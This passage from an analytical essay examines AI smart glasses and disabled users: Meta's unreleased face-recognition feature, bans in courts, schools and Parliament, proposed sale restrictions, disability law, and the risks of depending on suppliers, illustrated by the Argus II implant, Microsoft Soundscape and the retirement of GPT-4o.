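Face recognition would change what the glasses are for, whom they affect and how data is used. Meta considered it for its first glasses in 2021 but held back because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. The Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from February, reports that Meta revived the idea, calling it "Name Tag" internally.

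An internal Meta document from May 2025 set out a plan to release face recognition on the glasses to attendees of a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. Meta did not do so that year. The document acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and predicted that political turmoil in the United States would help the launch, because the civil society groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. Three people involved told the newspaper that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors' and make the assistant more useful.

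Meta was still deciding whom the glasses should recognise. The options included people already connected to the wearer on a Meta platform and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans said the feature would not identify everyone the wearer met.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) immediately wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, and to state enforcers, urging them to keep the feature off the market. More than 70 organisations later asked Meta to drop the plan.

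On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that it had found code for the feature in the Meta AI app, which owners use with their glasses. Meta had added the main components as early as January, while telling the public that it was still thinking the matter through, according to Android Authority's *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). If Meta had switched the system on, it would have worked roughly like this:

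1. An AI model finds a face in a picture from the glasses.
2. Another model crops the picture to the face.
3. A third turns the face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that represents its features.
4. The app compares this faceprint with others stored on the phone.
5. If one matches, the wearer gets an alert. If none does, the app keeps the cropped face for later processing.

The last step matters most to bystanders, since the app would have kept pictures of people it failed to recognise. However, the system was not running. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) reported that a security researcher reviewed the code and found no part of it sending biometric data to Meta. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, but that figure covers all versions, so it doesn't show how many phones held the code.

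Ryan Daniels, a Meta spokesperson, told Engadget that the code was only evidence of exploration, that nothing had shipped to consumers, and that Meta was "not building a central face database". The last assurance does not rule out millions of small databases on people's phones, which would still hold the faces of people who had never agreed to be included.

Meta's update of 5 June removed the facial recognition code from its smart glasses app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had confirmed WIRED's findings by examining the app's code without running it, and then reported that the recognition models, databases and alerts were gone. Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that Meta denied the timing was related to WIRED's report. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company could not explain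 how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". That is defensible if a feature means something customers can use, but it does not answer WIRED's questions about whether Meta had already created the face profiles and whether it would ever send the data to its own servers. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) lists these among ten questions that Meta declined to answer.

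In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company was still considering face recognition for its AI glasses. He said the top request from blind people was to know who was in the room, by which they meant people they knew. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) also quotes him on veterans with brain injuries, who want help remembering who they are talking to and how they know them.

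The feature still appears to be unreleased. *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026* (Holt, 2026) and *Meta unveils new AI glasses and major upgrades to muse Assistant* (Broderick, 2026) summarize Meta's annual product event on 23 September and highlight new glasses and a better assistant instead. Meta has not ruled the feature out. Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses* reports a filing for glasses that identify people nearby and record automatically, though companies patent many things they never sell.

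### Is access the reason or the excuse?

Critics can read the planned release of the feature, to blind people first and then to the public, as a way to limit opposition. Anyone who objected at the first stage would have seemed to be denying help to disabled people, and by the second stage the technology would already have been in use. This reading is more plausible because Meta hoped its opponents would be distracted and has a habit of presenting the glasses through good causes. Examples include the August event for veterans covered in WFTV's *Meta unveils AI-powered glasses to help blind veterans navigate daily life* (2026) and the museum project in Milan that Meta (2026) announced in October.

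The same order has an innocent explanation. A company testing face recognition would sensibly start with the people who need it most, and a conference brings many of them together. The reported wording shows that Meta wanted to avoid criticism, but not that it chose blind users as cover.

There is real demand for such glasses, whatever Meta's motives. Mike Buckley, chief executive of Be My Eyes, had discussed them with Meta for a year and called them "so important and powerful" for people with little or no sight, though his company is Meta's partner and he is not a neutral source. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, told the New York Times he would support a plan to offer the glasses at the federation's July conference, but he knew of no specific plan to do so.

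Sighted people recognise friends across a room without asking permission. A blind person often has to wait for others to speak, and may sit beside a friend for an hour without knowing it. Equal access is a strong argument for recognising acquaintances, but a much weaker one for matching strangers to Instagram accounts, which sighted people can't do by looking. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that face recognition threatens the "practical anonymity we all rely on", and a stalker could use the same alert as a blind commuter.

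Limiting recognition to acquaintances would also reduce mistakes. Suppose that a system has a chance *f* of wrongly matching a stranger's face to any one stored face, and that it compares each stranger with *N* stored faces. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If *f*, the chance of falsely matching a stranger to any one stored face, were one in a million (an invented figure), a wearer who stores 100 friends would get a false match for one stranger in 10,000. With a million stored faces, the wearer would get a false match for 63 per cent of strangers. Real errors are not independent, since relatives look alike, and a real system could narrow the search by location. But the smaller database is still better for both the wearer and strangers. The wearer can also check a match with a friend by saying the friend's name.

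The OrCam MyEye Pro already recognises faces that its wearer has stored, and it does so offline. Meta could offer a similar feature that recognises only the wearer's friends who have consented. If Meta insisted on including public accounts, its reason would have to be something other than access.

### When a safety limit removed access

Refusing all face analysis also deprives users of information, as blind testers of Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, found in 2023. Kashmir Hill reported in *OpenAI Worries About What Its Chatbot Will Say About People's Faces* (2023) that Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, had been getting descriptions of people until the app began replying that it had obscured their faces for privacy. Mosen thought blind people should have the same access to this information as sighted people.

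OpenAI restricted what the app could say about faces because the model could sometimes name well-known people from them and might make biased or mistaken judgements about someone's sex or mood. But the restriction also stopped the app from telling users whether a person in a family photograph was smiling, or what the users themselves looked like. In its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get such information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. After many testers objected, it worked on safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

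That compromise separated describing a face from identifying it, which the first restriction had treated as one function. Describing a face poses less risk to the person in the picture than identifying them does, because it requires no stored faceprint. But a description still doesn't answer the question that, according to Bosworth, blind users ask most often.

Meta prepared to add Name Tag without asking the people it would affect, and OpenAI removed a function from Be My AI without asking the people who used it. Blind users could complain in both cases, but neither product let them keep the version they wanted.

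### Do bounded tools creep too?

A device built for one job can acquire others. OrCam's range runs from a reader that recognises only text to one with an AI assistant, and Be My Eyes began with volunteer video calls and has added AI descriptions and customer service. In Kornweitz's essay, the owner of a single-function door-access system found a second use for its records without adding hardware. A captioning app could gain a new function in the same way if its maker began keeping transcripts that it used to discard. Everyone who spoke nearby would lose some privacy, even though the user would see the same captions.

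The maker of an offline reader can't switch on a new function remotely or collect pictures that never leave the device, so new functions usually arrive when the owner installs an update or buys a new model. Being offline protects the user more than the reader's narrow purpose does. A single-purpose reader that sent every photograph to its maker's servers would expose its user in much the same way as the Ray-Ban Meta.

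The firmest way to limit what functions a device can acquire is to leave out the sensor they need. Meta's camera-free Ray-Ban Audio, which TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) presents as an escape from the privacy backlash, can't start recognising faces after an update. But glasses that give access to print need a camera, which also makes face recognition possible and leads some venues to ban them.

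## What happens to disabled users when a general-purpose device is banned?

When a court confiscates camera glasses to stop people filming, owners also lose everything else the glasses do, because the guard at the door cannot disable only the camera. A sighted owner goes without music and phone calls for the morning, but a blind owner may be unable to read the notice listing which room each hearing is in.

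Single-purpose tools are less likely to be banned because they do fewer things that anyone would want to prohibit. However, some of the 2026 rules define the banned device by its parts, so they can also cover a single-purpose reading device.

### Courts and Parliament

New York's state courts have one of the strictest rules. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026), a memo to judges and court officials dated 1 July, banned eyewear and headwear that can record video or audio from every state courthouse, starting 20 July. The ban applies to parties, lawyers, witnesses, relatives and court employees. Anyone who arrives with smart glasses must leave them with uniformed staff. According to the memo, the ban is meant to prevent secret recording, which would break state law and court rules.

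According to a poster issued with the memo, people whose smart glasses have prescription lenses should bring an ordinary pair. Ordinary glasses don't replace the camera for someone who needs more than the lenses. The memo mentions no exception for disability. *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* (Andrus, 2026), a state bar association report from the day the ban began, doesn't mention one either.

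Winson writes in *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals* that courts and tribunals in England and Wales also confiscate the glasses at the entrance and return them when the owner leaves. Visitors may keep their smartphones, which can record just as well. Winson mentions no disability exception either.

The courts presumably treat phones differently because people notice when someone points a phone at a witness, while glasses point wherever the wearer looks. A blind visitor who has handed over the glasses can still use Be My Eyes on a phone, if the court permits it, though that takes up a hand. Being allowed to keep a phone doesn't help a visitor who cannot hold one.

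The UK Parliament's ban on smart glasses takes effect on 7 December 2026. It covers any wearable device with a camera, including pin badges and some earbuds, but not phones or current smart watches, according to Reuters' *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (2026). RTL Today's *UK parliament bans smart glasses on its grounds* (2026) reports that Parliament may grant exceptions on medical, accessibility or disability grounds.

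Because the definitions differ, each rule catches a different set of access devices.

| Device | New York courts | Courts in England and Wales | UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta | Banned | Confiscated at the door | Banned without an exception |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio (no camera) | Probably banned, because it has a microphone | Probably confiscated, as a Meta product | Allowed |
| OrCam MyEye (offline reader) | Unclear | Not named | Banned without an exception |
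| Smartphone | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed |

The New York wording covers devices that let the user record. A reading device that photographs a page and speaks the words, but doesn't let its wearer save anything, arguably falls outside it. A guard who sees a small camera clipped to someone's glasses may not accept that argument. Parliament's wording covers devices with cameras, so the OrCam's narrow range of functions doesn't help its owner there.

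### Schools, venues and streets

*Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) lists theatres, schools and courtrooms among those with bans, and Legal Cheek's *Courts ban Meta glasses* adds restaurants, pubs and the British promoter of Comic-Con. *Districts Expand Cellphone Bans to Target AI Smart Glasses. Why It Matters* (Langreo, 2026) reports that American school districts are extending their phone bans to smart glasses. Experts consider the glasses especially hard to regulate because teachers cannot easily tell when a pupil is using them. The British government also intends to rewrite its advice to schools so that pupils cannot wear them there, RTL Today reports.

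School rules can easily restrict access devices by accident, because so many now run on ordinary equipment. A general limit on screens covers the tablets that some pupils use to speak or to enlarge the whiteboard. A ban on earbuds stops a pupil from listening to a screen reader without disturbing the class. A purpose-built speech device is less likely to be mistaken for a toy.

Some institutions could manage the glasses instead of banning them. *How useful are smart glasses in improving accessibility in higher education?* (Nicholson-Benn, 2026) gives the example of a deaf student who uses captioning glasses. Jisc (2026), which advises British colleges and universities on technology, recommends that an institution give someone clear responsibility for checking how its smart glasses process personal data. This takes more work than a ban and doesn't settle what to do about a pair that a student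 bought privately.

Norway is considering a much wider rule. In October it proposed a temporary ban on AI glasses while it investigated "socially beneficial uses", according to Associated Press' *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026). The ban would apply in public places such as parks and shopping centres, but it would not be total. Reuters' *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026) reports that people could still use the glasses privately and film with consent. A blind Norwegian could use the glasses to read a medicine label at home but might have to put them away at the shops. Even if the investigation later led to an exemption for disabled people, they would have gone without the glasses in public until then.

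### Coaching and cheating

Some bans target the information that smart glasses give the wearer. Legal Cheek reports that the High Court found a litigant had been "assisted or coached" through smart glasses during cross-examination. The litigant denied receiving answers and said the glasses were not connected to his phone, but the judge rejected all his evidence. Liu (2026), in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, describes similar problems in East Asia, including two cases in May at an English test in South Korea.

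Turning off the camera would not prevent coaching, because the wearer could still hear advice through the device. Exams pose an even harder problem, because a vision-language model that can read a question aloud can usually answer it too, and the invigilator cannot hear which it is doing.

Single-purpose tools have a clear advantage where general-purpose devices are banned. British exam boards let some candidates use a reading pen, which scans a line of print and speaks it, provided that the pen has no dictionary, thesaurus or data storage. The boards can accept the pen because it does so little. An invigilator would have to trust a candidate much more to use a general assistant only for reading. A blind candidate would struggle to guide the pen along a line, but a computer with an ordinary screen reader can also read text aloud without being able to answer the exam questions.

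### What equality law requires

Equality law can require an organisation to make an exception to an otherwise lawful rule. There appears to be no published ruling in Britain or the United States on whether a court or exam board must let a disabled person keep smart glasses, so lawyers have to apply the general legal tests.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an organisation whose rule puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with other people must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. "Substantial" means more than minor or trivial. Organisations that serve the public must also plan for disabled people without waiting for a request.

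Suppose a blind woman attends an employment tribunal and normally uses Ray-Ban Metas to read signs and papers. She has a good argument that handing them over would put her at a substantial disadvantage, because a sighted visitor without the glasses can still read. The dispute would be about what is reasonable. She could offer not to record if she keeps the glasses, which is all the tribunal asks of people with phones. The tribunal could reply that she may use her own phone, or that it will send the papers in advance in a form that works with her screen reader and have someone guide her round the building. If those arrangements work, she would probably lose. A man who cannot use his arms would have a better case, because a phone could not replace the glasses for him.

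The Act exempts judicial functions, so a judge's order about glasses in the courtroom may fall outside the duty, though the judge must still ensure a fair hearing. A standing policy on what visitors may bring into the building looks more like administration, which the duty covers.

Employers owe a similar duty to disabled staff. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, advises that a blanket ban on smart glasses at work could "conceivably" breach this duty in some jurisdictions. The firm is right to be cautious, because an employer may have good reasons to keep cameras out of a hospital ward or a laboratory. An employer risks breaching the duty if it applies the ban without considering an individual's needs.

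In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state courts to make reasonable modifications to their rules unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. Courts must also provide communication aids where necessary and give primary consideration to the aid the disabled person requests. Because this is federal law, a blind litigant could ask a New York court for an exception even though the memo offers none. The court could refuse if it provided something equally effective, such as a person to read documents aloud. A witness who wanted to use a general assistant while giving evidence would have a weaker case, because the court needs to know the answers are the witness's own.

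The nearest American precedent is *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011), in which a federal appeals court upheld orders that let Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, take a bar exam on a computer with a screen reader and a magnifier. The examiners had offered a human reader and other aids. The court held that the arrangements must "best ensure" that an exam measures a candidate's ability and not the disability, so it was not enough that the examiners' alternatives suited other blind people. But Enyart's software could not answer the questions, so an exam board could follow that ruling and still refuse a general assistant.

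### The people in front of the camera

On 4 November 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Anna Sabine opened a debate on smart glasses and violence against women. According to Hansard's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2026), she described women who woke up after a night out to find that men wearing smart glasses had secretly filmed them and the videos had gone viral. The only warning is a small light on the frame, which some shops offer to remove. A teacher from the campaign group Stop Smart Glasses told her that he teaches teenagers to seek consent before they act, yet a girl who realises that a stranger is filming her has to go and ask him to stop.

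Sabine had also met RNIB, the sight-loss charity. She said that RNIB believes the technology can offer huge benefits but does not want to become a "fig leaf" for Meta, and that its members share everyone else's concerns. They may also have another, because a blind bystander cannot see the warning light.

Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who cannot use his arms, agrees that secret filming does harm, but he wants rules to separate recording from smart glasses' other functions. In Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026), Hughes describes making a hands-free video call to show a friend where he was in London. The glasses also let him photograph his goddaughter's graduation celebration and film his parents arriving after more than three years apart.

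Hughes accepts clear restrictions in courtrooms, changing rooms and medical settings. He objects to bans on the whole device, which also remove calls, messages and audio. For example, DEF CON, a hackers' conference, banned recording glasses even if they had prescription lenses. He wants regulators and organisations to assess the effect on disabled people before imposing such restrictions.

Descriptions are harder to separate from recording than calls or music. When a blind wearer asks what is on a supermarket shelf, the glasses photograph the shelf, and anyone standing beside it, and send the picture to Meta. Hughes points out in Aestumanda's *My smart glasses have one camera. This Waymo has 29* that the recording light on newer models stays off during some of these requests, because the picture is not meant for the wearer's gallery. Another shopper then can't tell whether the camera is in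 use, and may care more about where the picture goes than whether the wearer keeps it. In a courtroom, asking for a description might break the rule against taking images.

Processing the picture on the device would remove much of this difficulty. OrCam's reading devices already do this, and Hughes wants makers of mainstream glasses to do the same where they can. The camera would still capture bystanders, but their images would not reach a technology company.

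### The plan to sell only to people with sight loss

Sabine was doubtful about banning smart glasses in particular places. Australia has banned them from some areas, such as swimming pools, and she felt this implied that women were safe only there. On 30 November her party proposed restricting who can buy the glasses.

The Liberal Democrats' *Stop the SpecsOffenders* would require anyone buying glasses with cameras to show a certificate of vision impairment or evidence of an assessment by an NHS low vision professional. Only authorised retailers could sell them. Self (2026), in *Lib Dems*, adds that selling them or passing them on to anyone else would be an offence. The party also wants recording lights and shutter sounds that nobody can disable, and stricter limits on training AI with the footage.

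The Liberal Democrats are in opposition, but the government has also been moving towards restrictions. Hughes had earlier reported that the government had no plans for a law specific to smart glasses, but in the November debate the minister Satvir Kaur said it was looking into "restricting the sale to certain users". This could mean refusing some buyers, such as children, or selling only to approved ones. Self takes it as a hint of a ban on some buyers. *Mixed messages on smart glasses* (Black, 2026) reproduces a Guardian report in which Kaur also calls the glasses a "gamechanger" for visually impaired people. An exemption for them therefore seems likely, whatever form the restriction takes.

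The Liberal Democrat plan would limit who could buy a general-purpose device but leave most of its functions unchanged. An approved buyer's glasses could still film strangers and send pictures to Meta, and could gain face recognition later.

Hughes argues that this makes a prescription-only rule inconsistent, because a bystander's privacy does not depend on the wearer's diagnosis. In his view, the safeguards are adequate either for every wearer or for none, so a certificate makes no difference. That is true of a single encounter, but a society may accept the same risk for a greater benefit. For example, restaurants that refuse pets admit guide dogs, even though guide dogs shed just as much hair.

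The number of cameras also matters. Suppose a million people own the glasses and one in 500 secretly films strangers (both figures are invented). That would make 2,000 offenders. If only 50,000 approved people owned the glasses and misused them at the same rate, there would be 100. That drop could take years, though, because the plan restricts new sales but lets existing owners keep their glasses.

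### Who could not buy them

Hughes would not qualify unless he also had a sight problem. He has noticed that discussions of access and smart glasses tend to cover only blind and deaf people. He cites government survey figures of 16.7 million disabled people in the UK, 25 per cent of whom, or about 4.2 million, have impaired dexterity. Hughes warns against treating this as a forecast of demand, since many of them can use a phone or do not want the glasses. But if only one in a hundred needed them, the plan would still exclude about 42,000 people.

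People who can see print but cannot read it would also lose access. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) cites Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, who reports that most of his Ray-Ban Meta customers have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One man, who is practically illiterate, uses the glasses to have letters and the small print on packets of tablets read aloud. A single practice is a poor guide to the national market, but this customer needs much the same help as a blind person and could not get a certificate for it.

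Captions need only a microphone and a display, so deaf people could still buy captioning glasses without a camera. They could not buy a mainstream model that has both a display and a camera. People with dementia or a brain injury, who may want reminders about what they are looking at, could not get glasses with a camera unless they also had sight loss.

Some people with poor sight could have difficulty too. In England a consultant ophthalmologist certifies vision impairment, and not everyone who might qualify has been certified. The low vision assessment is open to more people, because the proposal sets no minimum level of impairment for it, but the buyer still needs an appointment. A blind visitor from abroad who broke a pair in London would probably have neither document.

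The rule against passing glasses on could also apply to people who are trying to help. A sighted woman who gave her old pair to her blind father might commit an offence. A charity that lends glasses for people to try, or distributes donated ones, might need authorisation as a retailer.

Accepting evidence of any relevant disability would solve much of this problem. But someone would have to decide which needs count, and Hughes asks what would happen to people whose needs nobody had considered. A broad list would exclude fewer disabled people, but it would also allow more cameras on the street and be easier to abuse.

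### Disclosure, stigma and price

To get an exception, a disabled person has to disclose an impairment, which may be to an official at Parliament and would be to a shop under the Liberal Democrat plan. Paul Arnold, deputy chief executive of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is severely visually impaired. In the ICO's *Digital voice assistants*, he recalls "a nagging sense of exposure" from sharing private aspects of life or having visible adaptations at home and at work. He was writing about voice assistants, but a person who must produce a medical certificate to buy a pair of glasses could well feel the same.

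Restricting sales might reduce a different kind of stigma. Brassington wrote to the Guardian in August that, after a week of coverage about "pervert glasses", his patients had begun to worry that strangers would assume the worst of them. If only people with sight loss could buy them, the public might come to see the glasses as it sees a white cane. But wearing them would then reveal a person's sight loss to everyone they met, and some wearers chose the glasses because they looked ordinary. Strangers would also have reason to stay suspicious while sighted owners kept their old pairs.

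Price may matter to more people than appearance. In a survey by McDonnall and colleagues, smart-glasses users mentioned affordability more often than having a mainstream product. Meta's glasses are cheaper than many other assistive devices, as Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence* notes, largely because Meta can sell them to everybody.

A restriction in Britain alone would hardly change the cost of making the glasses, since Meta would still sell them elsewhere, but it would raise the cost of selling them. If authorised retailers spent £2 million a year on checking documents and training staff, and sold 20,000 pairs a year (both invented figures), this would add £100 to the cost of each pair. Meta might also decide that the British market was too small to be worth supplying. If many countries adopted the same rule, the makers of camera glasses would have to spread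 their costs over as few customers as specialist firms such as OrCam do.

### Limits on people and limits on functions

Each way of restricting the glasses leaves a different group unprotected.

| Rule | Protection for bystanders | Disabled people who lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in one place | Strong, but only in that place | Everyone who needs the glasses there |
| Ban with exceptions | Strong, except against exempt wearers | Those whom staff refuse, or who do not know they can ask |
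| Sale only to people with sight loss | Weak at first, then grows as old pairs wear out | Those with other disabilities |
| Ban on recording only | Depends on how easily wearers can evade it | Those who record because they cannot hold another camera |

A ban on recording would preserve more access than a ban on the device, but Hughes could no longer take photographs with it. For ordinary public places, he prefers safeguards that make recording obvious, such as a prominent light, an audible signal where appropriate, and a camera that stops if someone covers the light. Meta recently added the last of these. The Liberal Democrats' plan also includes mandatory lights and sounds, which would protect bystanders from every new pair of glasses, no matter who wears them.

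These safeguards have to work for both disabled wearers and disabled bystanders. A recording signal should include both a light and a sound so that it warns deaf and blind bystanders. Hughes also objects to a suggestion that wearers should have to speak a command before recording, because some people cannot speak and voice assistants misunderstand others.

Warning people that smart glasses are recording is not enough in a courtroom, where recording is forbidden even if everyone notices it. Staff would need to know that recording was off, and with ordinary smart glasses they would have to take the wearer's word for it, as they do with phones. A hardware shutter or a restricted mode might give them better reason to let the glasses in.

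The right limit on what a device may do also varies from place to place. A traveller at a station needs descriptions of signs and platforms. A witness may need a document read aloud but must not get advice on how to answer, and an exam candidate may need the question read aloud but must not get the solution. A general assistant could in principle follow a different limit in each place, if the people in charge there could check that it did. An offline reader already comes close to what the court and the exam hall require, but it would be much less useful at the station.

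## What happens when a supplier changes or withdraws a device people depend on?

When a company shuts down a service or replaces the software behind it, users usually lose the old version for good. People who can easily switch to another product lose little, but disabled users often can't switch easily, and a supplier can take advantage of that long before it shuts anything down.

### The cost of leaving

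Economists call the money, time and trouble of changing suppliers a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that these costs tie customers to their early choices and give sellers lucrative power over existing customers. Firms compete for that power with low opening prices and introductory offers. Meta's gift of 15,000 pairs of glasses to an Irish charity could have the same effect as an introductory offer, whatever the motive.

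A user is better off leaving only when

gain from leaving > cost of leaving.

If a rival product is equally good, a supplier can worsen its terms by almost the full cost of switching before users have a reason to leave. Suppose two reading apps each cost $10 a month, switching between them costs a user $720 in time and fees, and the user expects to need such an app for three years (all invented figures). Spread over 36 months, switching costs $20 a month, so the user's current supplier can charge almost $30 a month before the user would do better by leaving. It could instead collect more data or answer fewer support calls, as long as the user minds this less than paying another $20 a month.

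For a disabled person, the cost of leaving can include:

- relearning, since someone who has memorised where hundreds of words are on a speech device will speak more slowly with a new layout
- setting up the new device with saved phrases, places, faces and contacts, which may not transfer
- an assessment by a specialist, and the wait for an appointment
- funding, if the insurer or employer that paid for the first device won't soon pay for a second
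- lost access in the meantime, which for a speech-device user can mean having no voice.

Saved data can be a large part of what makes switching to another service hard. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites Engels's argument that people who cannot take their data elsewhere have less bargaining power when a service gets worse. Other people's choices can also make it hard to switch. A rival to Be My Eyes would need sighted volunteers, who have little reason to join until blind people are calling.

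Mainstream products give disabled users some protection against high prices. A company that sells to everybody usually sets one price, and sighted customers, who can leave more easily, will not tolerate a very high one. But this protects disabled users only from changes that sighted customers also notice. Many sighted customers would leave if the subscription doubled, but few would leave because the settings menu had stopped working with a screen reader.

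A supplier that closes a product gives up its power over its customers, but it also forces all of them to take on the burden of leaving at once. People who choose to abandon a device can at least wait until they find something better.

### One long chain or five short ones

Even without a closure, a device that relies on its supplier's servers will sometimes stop working. If the four links that camera glasses rely on (phone, mobile connection, server and account) each work 99.5 per cent of the time and fail independently, all four work together

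0.995⁴ ≈ 98 per cent of the time.

The wearer then loses the assistant for about 174 hours a year, compared with 44 hours for a device with only one such link. Chance overlaps between failures make little difference, because the total would be 175 hours without any. If the same events caused all the failures, such as a dead phone battery that also cut the connection, the loss could be as low as 44 hours. Counting an offline reader as a single link is generous, because its battery and camera can fail too.

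The second calculation is about what else stops working when one job can't be done. The table compares five independent tools with one assistant that does all five jobs. Each of the six is out of action 1 per cent of the time.

| Hours in a year | Five tools | One assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 8,331 | 8,672 |
| One function is missing | 421 | 0 |
| Two or more are missing | 9 | 88 |
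| All five are missing | About three thousandths of a second | 88 |

Each function is unavailable for 88 hours a year in both cases, so the average loss is the same. The person with five tools has a broken one far more often, but the other four nearly always still work and can sometimes fill in. If the barcode scanner fails, for example, the text reader may still find the product's name on the packet. The person with one assistant has fewer outages, but each one takes away labels, captions, directions and messages together.

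Real tools are rarely this independent. Five apps on one phone all stop working if the phone breaks, and several may use the same company's AI model. A person who replaces five devices with five apps therefore loses much of the protection shown in the table.

### An implant whose maker ran out of money

Outages usually end, but if a company fails, its users can be left without help for as long as they own the device. Second Sight Medical Products made the Argus II, an implant that gave people blinded by an inherited eye disease a crude form of sight. A camera on a pair of sunglasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to 60 pixels. A transmitter on the glasses sent this pattern to electrodes in the eye, and the wearer saw patches of black, white and grey. The device's function was narrow, but it let Terry Byland, who had the implant, see the white stripes of a crossing and stay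 between them.

Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) presents Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris's IEEE Spectrum investigation of Second Sight, which made the Argus II eye implant. More than 350 people had received the implant. In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to them that it would stop making the device. It promised that the level of support would not change and said it had secured future supplies. In March 2020 the company ran out of money, laid off most of its engineers and rehabilitation specialists, and sold its equipment, including the shelves.

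Nobody told the users, and some found out when they had a medical problem and the company did not answer the phone. Ross Doerr, who received his implant in 2019, called his vision therapist after hearing rumours and learned that the company had just laid off the therapists and that he would not get a promised software upgrade. He told the programme that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

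The camera, processor and implant were all on the wearer's body, so the company's collapse did not switch them off. Byland's system still worked in February 2022, but he could not get it repaired if it broke. Second Sight had some spare glasses and processing units, but told its users about them only after the reporters began asking questions. Another user, Jeroen Perk, searched online forums for someone with parts to mend his processing unit, according to *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software* in Becker's Hospital Review. Nobody could repair the implants themselves, so the only remedy for a faulty one was surgery to remove it.

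Losing the manufacturer also made other medical care harder. Doerr's dentist was afraid to give him an X-ray, and when a doctor wanted an MRI to look for a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether it would be safe. According to Upworthy Science, he has mostly stopped using the implant, partly because he fears wearing it out.

Second Sight merged in 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, whose weight-loss implants became the main business. Second Sight's vision work passed to a unit called Cortigent, which MedTech Dive reports had seven employees. Byland did not think the engineers had acted in bad faith, and said they had worked hard until the funding ran out. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, quoted by BioEdge, Anders Sandberg points out that a moral duty to support implants achieves nothing once the company is bankrupt, so patients should be told of that risk before they consent.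 A warning would not have helped Doerr get an MRI, but it would have helped people decide whether to have the operation.

### An app that volunteers rebuilt

Microsoft Soundscape was also a single-purpose tool, but its maker was one of the world's richest companies. The free iPhone app played sounds that seemed to come from the direction of a shop, a junction or the user's destination, so blind people could build a picture of the area as they walked. In December 2022 Microsoft announced it would close the app. AppleVis' *Microsoft to Discontinue Its Soundscape App* (2022) includes comments from blind users, one of whom had discovered the app only a week earlier.

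Microsoft said it was "natural to end or transition some projects" as its research portfolio evolved. It published the code for anyone to use and removed the app from the App Store. People who already had the app could use it until the end of June 2023, a deadline Microsoft later extended to the end of August. After that, the app lost the cloud services it needed.

The Irish sight-loss charity NCBI helped Microsoft launch Soundscape in Ireland less than eighteen months before Microsoft announced its closure. NCBI's *Microsoft Soundscape Update Discontinued* (2023) argued that the closure ignored the effect on blind people's mobility and contradicted Microsoft's stated mission to empower every person on the planet.

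Volunteers from the Scottish Tech Army released a replacement on 31 August 2023, as the original service ended. According to their page *Soundscape*, they went from concept to working app in four months, and a charity, the Thomas Pocklington Trust, paid the hosting costs. They could do this because Microsoft had released the code and a single-purpose app was small enough for a volunteer team to take over.

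Changing apps still caused problems for some users. On AppleVis, one user reported being unable to transfer saved markers from the Microsoft app, and another could not get the new app in Serbia. As an example with invented figures, a person who had marked 40 places would need 80 minutes to mark them again at two minutes each, plus travel time to any places they could mark only in person.

The volunteers have since removed one weakness of the original. In its *Newsletter* (2025), the Scottish Tech Army reported that users of its Android version could download maps of anywhere in the world and use them offline. But the project has no dependable income, and Double Tap's *Soundscape Lands on Android* appeals for volunteers and help with funding.

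### GPT-4o, altered and then retired

A general assistant can change while the service stays open. OpenAI released the AI model GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed it and made GPT-5 the default, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers in response to protests. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen a specific model such as GPT-4o.

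On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had shaped its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to it soon had to move again.

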